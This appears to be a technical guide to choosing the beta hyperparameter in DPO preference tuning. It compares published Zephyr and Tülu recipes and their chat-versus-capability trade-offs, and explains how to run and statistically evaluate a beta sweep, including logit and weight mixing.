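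The sharp fall was on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. Ivison and colleagues attribute it to the data, which was mostly English in both SFT and DPO. That is plausible, but the scoring may also contribute. TydiQA's F1 score measures how closely the words of the model's answer match the key, so a model that begins to answer in full sentences loses points even if it understands the language as well as before. The 7-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval answers became 15% longer, and it lost 2 points on TydiQA. The two larger models' answers became 37% and 40% longer, and they lost 14 and 18 points. The published scores don't separate the two explanations.

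The 70-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks fell from 73.8 to 72.1 after DPO, but it would have risen by about one point without TydiQA, a multilingual benchmark. Developers would therefore keep the DPO model if they cared only about English, but might not if they needed other languages.

The AlpacaEval gains are not corrected for length, so longer answers may account for part of them. But length depends on more than beta. Zephyr and the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model were trained with the same reported DPO settings and the same preference dataset, yet Zephyr's answers averaged 2,721 characters and Tülu 2's averaged 1,437. Their AlpacaEval win rates were nearly equal, at 86.3% and 85.1%. Zephyr's own paper reports a win rate 4 points higher for Zephyr, so the same model can get different scores in two evaluations.

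None of these runs isolates the effect of beta, but they show that the recipe could raise chat scores substantially with little loss in English knowledge, math and coding. They are evidence about a beta of either 0.1 or 0.01, depending on which value the team actually used.

### The pilot sweep for Tülu 2.5

Ivison and colleagues trained the Tülu 2.5 models for their 2024 comparison of DPO and PPO. Before the main experiments, they tried DPO with betas of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and learning rates of 5×10⁻⁶, 5×10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁸ on the Anthropic HH dialogues and UltraFeedback. They chose a beta of 0.01 and a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷, again with three epochs.

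This is a real search over beta, but the paper gives neither the scores nor the measure used to choose the value. Readers therefore can't tell whether the chosen beta won narrowly on chat or by a wide margin on everything, and those results would support different conclusions.

In the main results, DPO on UltraFeedback with a beta of 0.01 raised the 13-billion-parameter model's instruction-following average, which covers AlpacaEval 1 and 2 and IFEval, from 44.2 for the SFT baseline to 52.8. MMLU barely changed, from 55.4% to 55.3%, while the average of GSM8K and BBH rose from 47.8 to 50.9 and the coding average rose from 45.1 to 45.9.

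Both studies use Tülu 2 13B as the SFT model, so their reported betas can be roughly compared. The 2023 DPO model, with a reported beta of 0.1, scored 55.3% on MMLU and averaged 49.5 on GSM8K and BBH. The 2024 model, with a reported beta of 0.01, scored the same on MMLU and averaged 50.9 on the other two. The two runs used different versions of UltraFeedback, and the 2023 run may also have used 0.01. Still, neither model lost ability on these tests.

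The preference data made a much larger difference to coding. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same SFT model, which had a coding average of 45.1, on 14 datasets. The resulting averages ranged from 37.7 with votes from Chatbot Arena to 46.6 with PRM800K, a set of math solutions. Pairs from two collections of web posts also lowered the coding average by about 5 points. MMLU stayed within a point of the SFT score on every dataset. If a model gets worse at coding after DPO, it therefore makes sense to check the preference pairs before beta.

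PPO kept slightly more ability than DPO on the same data. Averaged over five datasets, it scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning. Ivison and colleagues also tuned PPO's own KL penalty, settling on 0.05 with smaller reward models and 0.0325 with larger ones. The Tülu 3 experiments also used both values.

### Tülu 3's preference-tuning runs

Tülu 3 is the first of these recipes with published scores at several betas. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, started from an early SFT version of their Llama 3.1 model and trained it on UltraFeedback with four methods. These were standard DPO, length-normalized DPO without an NLL term, SimPO and PPO. They compared the results by the average score over their benchmarks:

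| Method | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Batch size | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT model | | | | | 55.7 |
| Standard DPO | 0.1 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 2 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 10 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 15 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 55.7 |
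| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 1×10⁻⁷ | 3 | 32 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 32 | 57.3 |
| SimPO (margin ratio 0.5) | 2 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 128 | 51.8 |
| SimPO (margin ratio 0.3) | 10 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 128 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 0.0325 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 1 | 64 | 54.5 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 1×10⁻⁶ | 1 | 64 | 55.5 |

Only two groups of runs differ in beta alone: the four length-normalized DPO runs at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁷ for three epochs, and the two PPO runs, where beta is the explicit KL penalty. The SimPO runs also differ in the target margin between the two answers, and there is only one standard DPO run.

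In the four comparable DPO runs, the average score rose with every increase in beta, from 46.8 at a beta of 2 to 55.7 at 15. The model scored almost 9 points lower than before DPO at the lowest beta, and matched its earlier score at the highest. PPO also scored one point higher with the larger penalty, but that difference could be chance because there was only one run per setting.

Lambert and colleagues still chose a beta of 5 rather than 15. Increasing beta from 5 to 15 had raised the average by 2.3 points, but at a beta of 5, cutting the learning rate to a fifth raised it by 2.7 points, and training for one epoch instead of three raised it by 3.9. All three changes limit how far the model moves from its reference, so three epochs at 5×10⁻⁷ were probably too much training for a beta of 5.

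The table doesn't show whether 5 is the best beta for a one-epoch run, because no other beta was tried at that length. At three epochs, 10 and 15 both did better than 5. The same might be true at one epoch, or the order might reverse. In Leng and colleagues' one-epoch sweep on Olmo 3 7B, a beta of 2 gave the best average.

### What the average score measures

Lambert and colleagues weight every benchmark equally. Their development set has twelve scores, and only one, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, is a chat score from a judge. Two scores are for math (GSM8K and MATH), two for coding (HumanEval and HumanEval+) and three for knowledge and truthfulness. The other four are IFEval, a safety average and two reasoning tests.

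The chat score therefore has a weight of one twelfth, so a 12-point gain on AlpacaEval raises the average by one point. If a lower beta gained those 12 points but lowered each of the seven math, coding and knowledge scores by 2 points, the average would fall and the developers would reject that beta. A team that judged the same two models by AlpacaEval alone would choose the lower beta.

The weighting also helps to explain the collapse at a beta of 2. The paper gives only the average for that run, but AlpacaEval can't account for much of the loss. The final 8-billion-parameter SFT model had a win rate of 12.4%. If the early version had a similar win rate, a fall to zero would have lowered the average by only about one point, so nearly 8 of the 9 points lost must have come from the other benchmarks.

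This is the clearest sign in any of these recipes that a low beta can damage more than chat. It is also evidence on whether a higher beta alone could have protected the Gemma model that Leng and colleagues trained at a beta of 2 without an NLL term. The loss here has no NLL term either, and raising beta was enough to prevent most of the damage. But the model and data are different, so a higher beta might not have protected Gemma.

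It is unclear whether the damage is lost ability or answers that repeat themselves or ignore the expected format. Lambert and colleagues blame repetition and formatting for many of the lowest scores in their comparison of released models. They don't give a breakdown for the beta runs, so there is no way to tell how much of the loss was in math or coding.

### The case for length normalization

Lambert and colleagues adopted length-normalized DPO because it was the only method that improved on the SFT model's average. Their table supports this choice less strongly than it appears to, because the two runs that beat the SFT model used either one epoch or a lower learning rate, and standard DPO was tested with neither. At three epochs and the same learning rate, standard DPO and length-normalized DPO with a beta of 10 both scored 55.2. Standard DPO might have done just as well with one epoch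 or a beta of 0.01.

*SimPO* (2024), from which Lambert and colleagues took this form of the loss, also gives reason to doubt that length normalization is generally better. In its tests with DPO, normalization helped significantly in only one set-up, a Mistral model trained on pairs with a strong length bias. The benefit was inconsistent elsewhere. Developers have good reason to normalize when their chosen answers are much longer than the rejected ones, but they may not need to with other data.

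The poor SimPO results in the table probably reflect the settings or the data as well as the method. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a later SimPO experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. In each training pair, the preferred answer came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The search covered four combinations of beta and margin and two dataset sizes. The best SimPO model beat the SFT model by 5.2 points on average and came within about a point of DPO, whereas both earlier runs finished below their SFT model. This search doesn't isolate the effect of beta either, because beta and the margin changed together.

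### Tülu 3's final models

For the released models, Lambert and colleagues kept a beta of 5 and one epoch but changed the data. They collected answers from a pool of models, including their own SFT model, and had GPT-4o rate the answers. The final mix had 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. With batches of 128, training the smaller model took about 2,100 steps, close to the roughly 1,900 in the successful one-epoch run on UltraFeedback.

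They didn't report another search over beta on the new data or at the larger size. At 70 billion parameters, they tuned the learning rate instead. With the final data mix, a rate of 2×10⁻⁷ gave an average score of 74.35 and 5×10⁻⁷ gave 71.14. With an earlier mix, the higher rate did better, averaging 72.74 against 71.17. If the best learning rate can change with the data, the best beta may change too.

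These are the scores before and after DPO, in percent:

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 |
| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts | 86.2 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 |
| Safety average | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 |
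| Average of all twelve | 60.6 → 64.7 | 72.6 → 76.2 |

Chat, math and MMLU scores all improved at both sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, AlpacaEval accounts for 43% of the rise in the average, and the two math benchmarks account for another 38%. Since a normalized beta of 5 counts as low on the standard scale, this is another case where a low beta did not damage math.

Coding scores fell slightly at 8 billion parameters, by about four HumanEval problems. The score counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passes, so more varied attempts tend to raise it. DPO tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, so a model could lose a few points even if its first attempts were as good as before. Safety scores fell by more than 5 points at both sizes, a larger loss than any in math, coding or knowledge.

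The preference data included prompts from math and coding datasets, which may have helped protect these abilities. But when Lambert and colleagues added preference pairs built specifically for math and for code, neither set improved its target benchmarks, and both slightly lowered the overall average.

The 405-billion-parameter model did show a trade-off. DPO raised its length-controlled win rate from 30.4% to 49.8% but lowered its MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%. The next stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model receives a reward only when a program confirms that its answer is correct. This stage raised the MATH score to 67.3% and the win rate slightly, to 51.4%. In a recipe with such a stage, the final math score matters more than the one straight after DPO, so a developer might accept a beta that lowers the math score by a few points during DPO.

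### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI also develops the Olmo models. Leng and colleagues' sweep on Olmo 3 7B suggests that reusing Tülu 3's beta of 5 would have done only slightly worse than a beta of 2.

That comparison is limited because Leng and colleagues added an NLL term, which Tülu 3 didn't use and which may make a beta of 2 safer. They also ran the experiments themselves, so their results don't show which beta the institute chose for its Olmo releases.

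### How far the recipes balanced chat against ability

The table lists the Zephyr and Tülu settings as reported in their papers. It omits the released Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 models, so the pattern may not hold for them.

| Recipe | Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Epochs | Preference data | Basis for beta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr 7B (2023) | Standard DPO | 0.1 (other accounts give 0.01) | 5×10⁻⁷ | 3 | UltraFeedback | No sweep in the paper |
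| Tülu 2, 7B to 70B (2023) | Standard DPO | 0.1 (a later paper gives 0.01) | 5×10⁻⁷ | 3 | UltraFeedback | Copied from Zephyr |
| Tülu 2.5 13B (2024) | Standard DPO | 0.01 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 3 | 14 datasets, UltraFeedback the best | Pilot sweep of three values, scores unpublished |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 271,409 new pairs | Runs on UltraFeedback, compared by average score |
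| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 | 2×10⁻⁷ | 1 | 334,302 new pairs | Same value as 8B, with a search over learning rate only |

None of these teams published chat and capability scores side by side at different betas. Zephyr's developers used a chat benchmark to choose the number of epochs. Tülu 2's developers trained with borrowed settings and checked for lost abilities only afterward. The Tülu 2.5 team tried several values of beta but didn't say how they chose among them.

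Tülu 3 came closest to balancing chat against math, coding and knowledge. Its average gave far more weight to the latter three, so a beta that raised AlpacaEval at their expense would probably not have been chosen. But that weighting came from the number of benchmarks of each kind, and two betas with similar averages could still have different strengths. The choice of 5 also rests on a few runs with an early model and older data. It is a reasonable starting point for length-normalized DPO over a single epoch, but there is no good reason to treat it as optimal.

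## How to run a beta sweep and choose a value

A published beta suits the model, data and number of updates it was published with, so a developer who changes any of these should run a new sweep. This is practical for models of moderate size. In *LSC-DPO*, training an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took less than two hours on four H200 GPUs, so trying five betas would take about ten hours. It is harder to measure both chat win rates and math, coding and knowledge scores on the same models, and to decide in advance how much of one to give up for the other.

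### The procedure

1. Score the SFT model on every benchmark, using the prompts, decoding settings and grading scripts that the trained models will get later. Without these scores there is no way to calculate capability retention.
2. Write down the largest acceptable loss on each benchmark before training anything. Separate limits are safer than a limit on the average, because a large gain on one test can offset a serious loss on another.
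3. Choose a grid on the right scale for the loss. For standard DPO, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 are sensible values, each about three times the one before. For length-normalized DPO, 2, 5, 10 and 15 cover the values that published recipes have used. If the best result comes from the lowest or highest beta, extend the grid in that direction.
4. Keep the data, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs the same in every run, along with the rule for choosing a checkpoint.
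5. During training, log the KL divergence from the reference model, the length of the answers and the probability of the chosen answers. To estimate the KL divergence, sample answers from the trained model to a few hundred held-out prompts, then average the log-ratio of their probabilities under the two models.
6. Put the results in one table with a row for each beta and another for the SFT model. Each row should give the raw and length-controlled win rates beside every capability score.
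7. Train the two or three best candidates again with new random seeds, and base the final choice on those runs.

In the summarization experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, low-beta runs often peaked early and then got worse, so always taking the last checkpoint puts low betas at a disadvantage. It is fairer to save several checkpoints from every run and take the one with the best chat score among those within the capability limits. The best of several scores may be high partly by chance, which is another reason to repeat the finalists.

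A sweep at one learning rate finds the best beta for that rate only. If the logged KL shows that the model stays very close to its reference even at the lowest beta, the runs are too short or the learning rate is too low, and the sweep will be of little use for choosing beta. If there is compute to spare, testing a second learning rate is usually more informative than testing two more betas between the existing ones.

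A developer should also choose beta on different prompts from those used in the final report. *LSC-DPO* chose a range for its method's settings on a separate part of the Anthropic HH data before running AlpacaEval 2. For the answer-key benchmarks, a developer can choose beta on half of the questions and report scores on the other half, though this makes both the choice and the scores noisier.

### How large a difference has to be

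If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The table's last column gives the smallest gap between two models' scores that would be significant at the 5% level if each model had answered its own random set of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score (%) | Standard error (points) | Significant gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
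| GSM8K | 1,319 | 40 | 1.35 | 3.7 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 57 | 3.87 | 10.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 20 | 1.41 | 3.9 |

The AlpacaEval figure is slightly too high because the formula assumes that each comparison is a clear win or loss. The judge instead gives a probability, which varies less. The actual standard errors in *LSC-DPO* were 1.0 to 1.2 points.

In a sweep, all the models answer the same questions, so much smaller differences are detectable. Some of the sampling error comes from whether a test happens to contain many hard questions, and a hard set lowers both models' scores. Comparing the models question by question removes that shared part. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the SFT model gets right and $c$ the number that only the DPO model gets right. Then

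$$\text{change}=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the change in score and barely affect its standard error. Suppose that after DPO a model fails 80 GSM8K problems it used to solve and solves 54 it used to fail. Its score falls by 26 problems, or 2.0 points, which is more than twice the paired standard error of 0.9 points. If the same two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the fall would look like chance.

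Paired comparison requires the result for each question, so evaluation scripts should save per-question results as well as the total. The same approach works for raw win rates, using the judge's preference on each prompt. Length-controlled win rates come from a regression, so the simplest method is to resample the 805 prompts many times, refit the regression for both models each time and look at the spread of the differences between their win rates.

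HumanEval scores are still imprecise even with pairing. If DPO breaks nine problems and fixes four, the score drops by 3.0 points with a standard error of 2.2. Sampling several programs per problem removes some of the randomness, but there are still only 164 problems, so a second coding benchmark would help more.

Pairing doesn't account for differences between training runs. In *Latent Preference Coding*, Gong, Guan and colleagues (2025) report five DPO runs on Mistral 7B with different random seeds, all at beta 0.1 on UltraFeedback. The GSM8K scores ranged from 39.6% to 40.5%, and their standard deviation was about 0.4 points. The standard deviation is much smaller than the 1.35 points in the table because all five runs answered the same questions.

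Other set-ups can be less stable. In Gong and colleagues' own method, the model learns a set of codes that stand for different reasons to prefer an answer. They also ran this method five times on the same model and benchmark, and its scores ranged from 41.0% to 48.4%. Depending on the seed, a single run could have put it between one and eight points above DPO's average. They don't say whether the seeds changed the training or only the evaluation, so the 0.4 for DPO may understate the effect of retraining.

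With three seeds at each of two betas and a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.3 points. With the less stable method's standard deviation of 3.2, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and three seeds would be little help in choosing between the betas. The averages should include only the repeat runs, not the first run from the sweep, because luck usually inflates the winner's score in a sweep.

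### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer sweeps beta for standard DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. Before training, they decide to accept a loss of at most 2 points on GSM8K, 5 on HumanEval and 1 on MMLU. The results below are invented.

| Beta | KL per answer | Length (tokens) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | MMLU (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
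| SFT model | 0 | 210 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 50.0 | 57.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 230 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 62.6 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 290 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 50.2 | 56.7 | 62.7 |
| 0.01 | 28 | 380 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 48.9 | 56.1 | 62.4 |
| 0.003 | 75 | 540 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 44.7 | 52.4 | 62.2 |

The model trained with a beta of 0.003 has the best chat score on both measures, but its 5.3-point loss on GSM8K rules it out. Rejecting it gives up less chat quality than the raw win rates suggest. Lowering beta from 0.01 to 0.003 raised the raw win rate by 5 points but the length-controlled rate by only 2, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain.

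Of the remaining betas, 0.01 has the highest chat score. Its measured losses are all within the limits, but its true losses may not be. If the paired standard error on GSM8K is 0.9 points, the 95% interval for the change at 0.01 runs from −2.9 to +0.7, so the true loss could be larger than 2 points. At 0.03 the interval runs from −1.6 to +2.0, which rules out a loss that large. On HumanEval, with a standard error of 2.2 points, the intervals for the two betas extend to similar losses, 5.5 points at 0.01 and 4.9 at 0.03.

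A developer who treats the limits as hard requirements should therefore choose 0.03 and give up 4.5 points of length-controlled win rate. One who only wants to avoid an obvious loss can choose 0.01. Either choice is defensible, but the developer should decide which rule to apply before seeing the table. Scoring both models on the 5,000 problems in MATH takes little compute and would provide more evidence. If the result is still unclear, a run at 0.02 may be worthwhile.

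### Scanning several betas from one training run

For a much larger model, even four runs may be too expensive. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe how to approximate other betas from a single trained model. The method uses the formula for the optimal model, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Dividing beta by some number $\lambda$ raises this factor to the power $\lambda$. Since the factor is proportional to the ratio between the trained model and the reference model, it follows that

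$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left[\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

This is exact for the ideal models, but turning it into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer. Liu and colleagues instead apply the same rule to one token at a time. Before a language model produces probabilities for the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. With $h_{\text{DPO}}$ and $h_{\text{ref}}$ for the two models' logits, the mixed model draws its next token from

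$$\operatorname{softmax}\big[\lambda\,h_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the reference model, and $\lambda=1$ gives the trained model. If training used a beta of 0.1, $\lambda=0.5$ approximates a beta of 0.2 and $\lambda=2$ approximates a beta of 0.05.

For example, suppose the reference model gives two candidate tokens, A and B, logits of 2 and 1, and the trained model gives them 1 and 2. The reference model chooses B 27% of the time and the trained model 73%. At $\lambda=0.5$ the mixed logits are equal and B's share is 50%. At $\lambda=2$ they are 0 and 3, and B's share is 95%. Going from a beta of 0.1 to 0.01 requires $\lambda=10$, which gives logits of −8 and 11 and makes B nearly certain. Extrapolating that far makes the mixed model almost always follow a mild preference in the trained model, or an accident of its training.

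In the main test, Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model on Reddit summaries by reinforcement learning at a beta of 0.1. They then compared mixtures that approximated betas from 0.2 down to 0.01 with models trained at those values, with PaLM 2 judging summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates agreed well, even for betas below 0.1, and both methods showed that 0.1 was too high. With DPO on the same task, the mixtures suggested that the best beta was above 0.1, and their scores again rose and fell with those of the retrained models.

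The mixed and retrained models agreed less closely on another measure, the share of preference pairs in which a model gives the chosen answer a higher average probability per token than the rejected one. The gap between them widened as $\lambda$ rose above 1. Text quality also suffered at high values of $\lambda$. When asked to rewrite a list of arguments as prose, a model copied them word for word and became incoherent at $\lambda=5$.

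It therefore seems safer to train at the lowest beta of interest and mix back toward the reference model than to extrapolate from a high one. For a run at 0.01, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 corresponds to a beta of 0.1. The equivalence is approximate because it assumes the run reached its optimum, which a single epoch of DPO doesn't do. It also fails if the loss includes an NLL term, because beta doesn't scale that term. If the low-beta run has collapsed, its mixtures may be poor at every $\lambda$ except those close to zero, and the scan should then start from a higher beta.

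Liu and colleagues also used the method on Zephyr, with striking results for math. They mixed the released SFT and DPO models at values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 and scored each mixture on MT-Bench. The score was about as high as it got at $\lambda=1$, but it was nearly as good at 0.5. They guessed that a higher beta would protect the SFT model's abilities at little cost in chat, so they trained one new model at a beta of 0.2. These are the scores, with the released model's beta as the paper gives it:

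| Model | MT-Bench | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr SFT | | 36.5 | 61.4 | 43.6 |
| Released Zephyr, beta 0.1 | 7.37 | 12.7 | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| Retrained, beta 0.2 | 7.23 | 30.0 | 61.8 | 54.7 |

This result strongly supports the usual claim about beta and math, and it includes a chat score and an SFT baseline from the same models. The 17-point GSM8K gap is far outside sampling error, but the MT-Bench gap is well within it. However, the comparison covers only two betas, with one run of each, and different teams trained the two models. Differences in code or settings could have contributed, and if the released Zephyr used 0.01, as some accounts suggest, the betas differed by a factor of twenty rather than two. The result also conflicts with the *LSC-DPO* run at 0.01, where GSM8K did not fall. Zephyr trained for three epochs with small batches,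 so it had many more updates in which to drift.

Mixing logits requires running both models for every token, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. That is more acceptable for a scan than for a product. Liu and colleagues recommend using the scan to find promising betas and then retraining only at those. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead describes training a single model to match the mixed distribution by minimizing the KL divergence between the two. This requires one training run per mixture, so it makes more sense for deployment than for a scan.

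### Mixing the weights

A cheaper alternative is to mix the models' weights instead of their logits. With $\theta$ for a model's weights, the mixture is

$$\theta_\lambda=\theta_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{DPO}}-\theta_{\text{SFT}})$$

Mixing weights produces one ordinary model that runs at normal speed. It comes close to mixing logits when the changes in the weights are small, because the logits then change roughly in proportion. This doesn't hold for larger changes, and in Liu and colleagues' test on Zephyr, mixing weights scored worse on MT-Bench than mixing logits. Weight mixing is still worth trying if a DPO model narrowly fails a capability limit, because it takes minutes and needs no training.

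Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, went beyond the trained model, testing values of $\lambda$ from 1.1 to 1.5. Values between 0 and 1 usually gave scores between those of the two original models, while going past 1 improved the AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores of all twelve open models they tested. For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, the raw win rate rose from 15.4% to 23.0% and the length-controlled rate from 21.2% to 25.7%.

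Longer answers explain much of the gain in win rate for some models. InternLM2 20B gained 10.1 points in raw win rate but only 2.4 after controlling for length. Zheng and colleagues warn that extrapolation amplifies whatever the model learned in training, including a bias toward longer answers.

Extrapolation helped most when models had trained too little. Running DPO on Zephyr's SFT model with a fifth of the UltraFeedback pairs gave a length-controlled win rate of 12.9%, which extrapolation raised to 21.3%. Training on all the pairs gave 17.3%, or 20.2% with extrapolation. In a sweep, if extrapolation improves the chat score a lot, the run probably stopped too close to its reference, and a lower beta, a higher learning rate or more steps might give the same improvement. If extrapolation lowers the chat score, the beta is unlikely to be too high.

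### When no beta passes

Sometimes every beta with a worthwhile chat score pushes a capability score past its limit. An earlier checkpoint and a weight mixture are the quickest options, since neither needs a new run. The next option is gentler training at the same beta. In the early Tülu 3 experiments, reducing training from three epochs to one raised the average score more than a tripling of beta did.

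If the log shows a steep fall in the probability of the chosen answers, the obvious remedy is to add an NLL term, which prevented the collapses that Leng and colleagues saw without it. Gupta and colleagues explain that the fall is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers that are about as good, such as paraphrases, but harmful if it goes to bad ones. The developer can't distinguish these cases from the training log, but can usually do so by reading twenty sampled answers. Since the NLL term changes how far the model moves at a given beta, the developer should repeat at least part of the sweep after adding it.

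If math or coding scores fall while the others hold steady, the preference data may contain nothing that protects those skills. A developer can add such data by having the SFT model write several solutions to each problem, checking them against an answer key or unit tests, and pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. There is less evidence that this works than its popularity suggests, and the Tülu 3 team's extra math and code pairs did not raise the scores they targeted. A developer can test whether the pairs help by training with and without them at the same beta and for the same number of steps.

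If the raw win rate climbs much faster than the length-controlled one as beta falls, the model is learning to write longer answers. One response is length-normalized DPO, which requires a new grid of beta values. Another is to filter the data, such as by dropping pairs in which the chosen answer is more than twice as long as the rejected one, or by selecting pairs so that the chosen answer is longer about half the time. Filtering doesn't change the loss or the scale of beta, so the results are easier to compare with the first sweep. A length penalty is riskier for math, since it lowered Llama 3 8B's GSM8K score by almost ten points.

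### Methods that adapt beta during training

A developer could also let beta change during the run. β-DPO, from Wu and colleagues, raises beta for batches in which the gap between chosen and rejected answers is large. ε-DPO makes small changes to beta as training proceeds, so the initial value matters less. LSC-DPO is designed to keep the weight in the DPO gradient near a fixed level instead of letting it shrink.

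After each batch, LSC-DPO multiplies beta by a correction:

$$\beta\;\leftarrow\;\beta\,\exp\big[-\eta\,(\beta m-z^*)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the average log-ratio margin in the batch, $z^*$ is the target for $\beta m$, and $\eta$ sets how fast beta adjusts. Beta falls when $\beta m$ is above the target. At equilibrium beta equals $z^*/m$, so it shrinks as the margin grows.

In the plain DPO run at a beta of 0.01, the gradient weight ended at 0.343, which corresponds to a margin of about 65. At that margin, the best target for Llama 3 8B, 0.4, gives an equilibrium beta of roughly 0.006. An LSC-DPO run that starts at 0.01 therefore probably spends much of its time at betas below 0.01, near the fixed values that Gorbatovski and colleagues found best for chat.

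*LSC-DPO* compares all three methods with fixed-beta DPO on Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, using five starting values of beta. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the raw win rate, in percent.

| Starting beta | DPO, fixed beta | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 19.2 / 17.7 | 16.6 / 16.5 | 19.6 / 17.6 | 22.7 / 21.1 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 / 7.7 | 10.5 / 7.8 | 15.6 / 13.2 | 19.6 / 18.3 |
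| 0.1 | 8.7 / 5.8 | 10.8 / 7.8 | 12.9 / 9.8 | 19.1 / 17.2 |
| 0.3 | 8.3 / 4.8 | 7.3 / 4.7 | 8.8 / 5.9 | 15.3 / 14.1 |
| 0.8 | 6.6 / 3.9 | 6.9 / 3.8 | 6.9 / 4.5 | 15.2 / 13.4 |

β-DPO was hardly less sensitive to the starting value than ordinary DPO, and at 0.01 it did worse. ε-DPO recovered part of the loss from starting at 0.05 or 0.1 but did little for higher values. LSC-DPO helped everywhere. From a start of 0.1, though, it only matched fixed DPO at 0.01 (19.1% against 19.2%), which a developer could get by changing one number.

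A well-tuned fixed beta is the better comparison. LSC-DPO beats fixed DPO at a beta of 0.01 by 3.5 points, a little over twice the standard error if the scores are treated as independent. Schedules that moved beta between the same two endpoints without feedback scored between 19.1% and 20.3%, so the feedback may help. But the sweep included no fixed beta below 0.01. Fixed DPO at 0.005 or 0.003 might close the gap, so LSC-DPO's advantage over a well-tuned fixed beta is unproven.

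LSC-DPO also adds a setting to tune, its target. Llama 3 8B had a length-controlled win rate of 22.7% with a target of 0.4, 14.7% at 0.3, and 4.3% at 0.2, the last of which is below the SFT model's 6.8%. A smaller target means a lower beta at any margin, so the runs with lower targets probably moved too far from the reference model. Qwen3 8B did best at 0.35 and declined much less at 0.2 than Llama 3 8B did.

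The comparison only scores chat, so it can't show whether any adaptive method gives a better trade-off. The paper does report capability scores, at one setting per method. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B scored 49.2% before preference training, 55.0% after plain DPO, and between 53.2% and 54.0% after the three adaptive methods. These figures don't suggest that adapting beta protects math better than a fixed value does. A developer whose sweep has failed on capability should probably try the other remedies before an adaptive method.

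### Common mistakes

Many teams choose a checkpoint or hyperparameters by chat score and look at other benchmarks only afterward. According to Gupta and colleagues, SimPO's developers tuned its learning rate, beta and margin this way, picking the final model by its win rate on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2. Zheng and colleagues used a reward model's score on UltraFeedback prompts to choose how far to extrapolate. This is fine if chat is the only goal, but the chosen model's math score then covers only the best setting for chat, and a slightly different setting might have preserved both chat and math performance.

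Choosing beta by an average of capability scores is risky because the average can hide a large drop on one benchmark. On the six benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, Zephyr's SFT model averaged 59.8% and the released model, trained from it with DPO, averaged 59.2%. Yet the GSM8K score fell by 24 points. A 14-point rise on TruthfulQA and smaller gains elsewhere made up for most of that drop.

Another mistake is to compare beta values across losses that scale beta differently. A better way to compare losses is to plot each run's scores against its measured KL divergence instead of beta.
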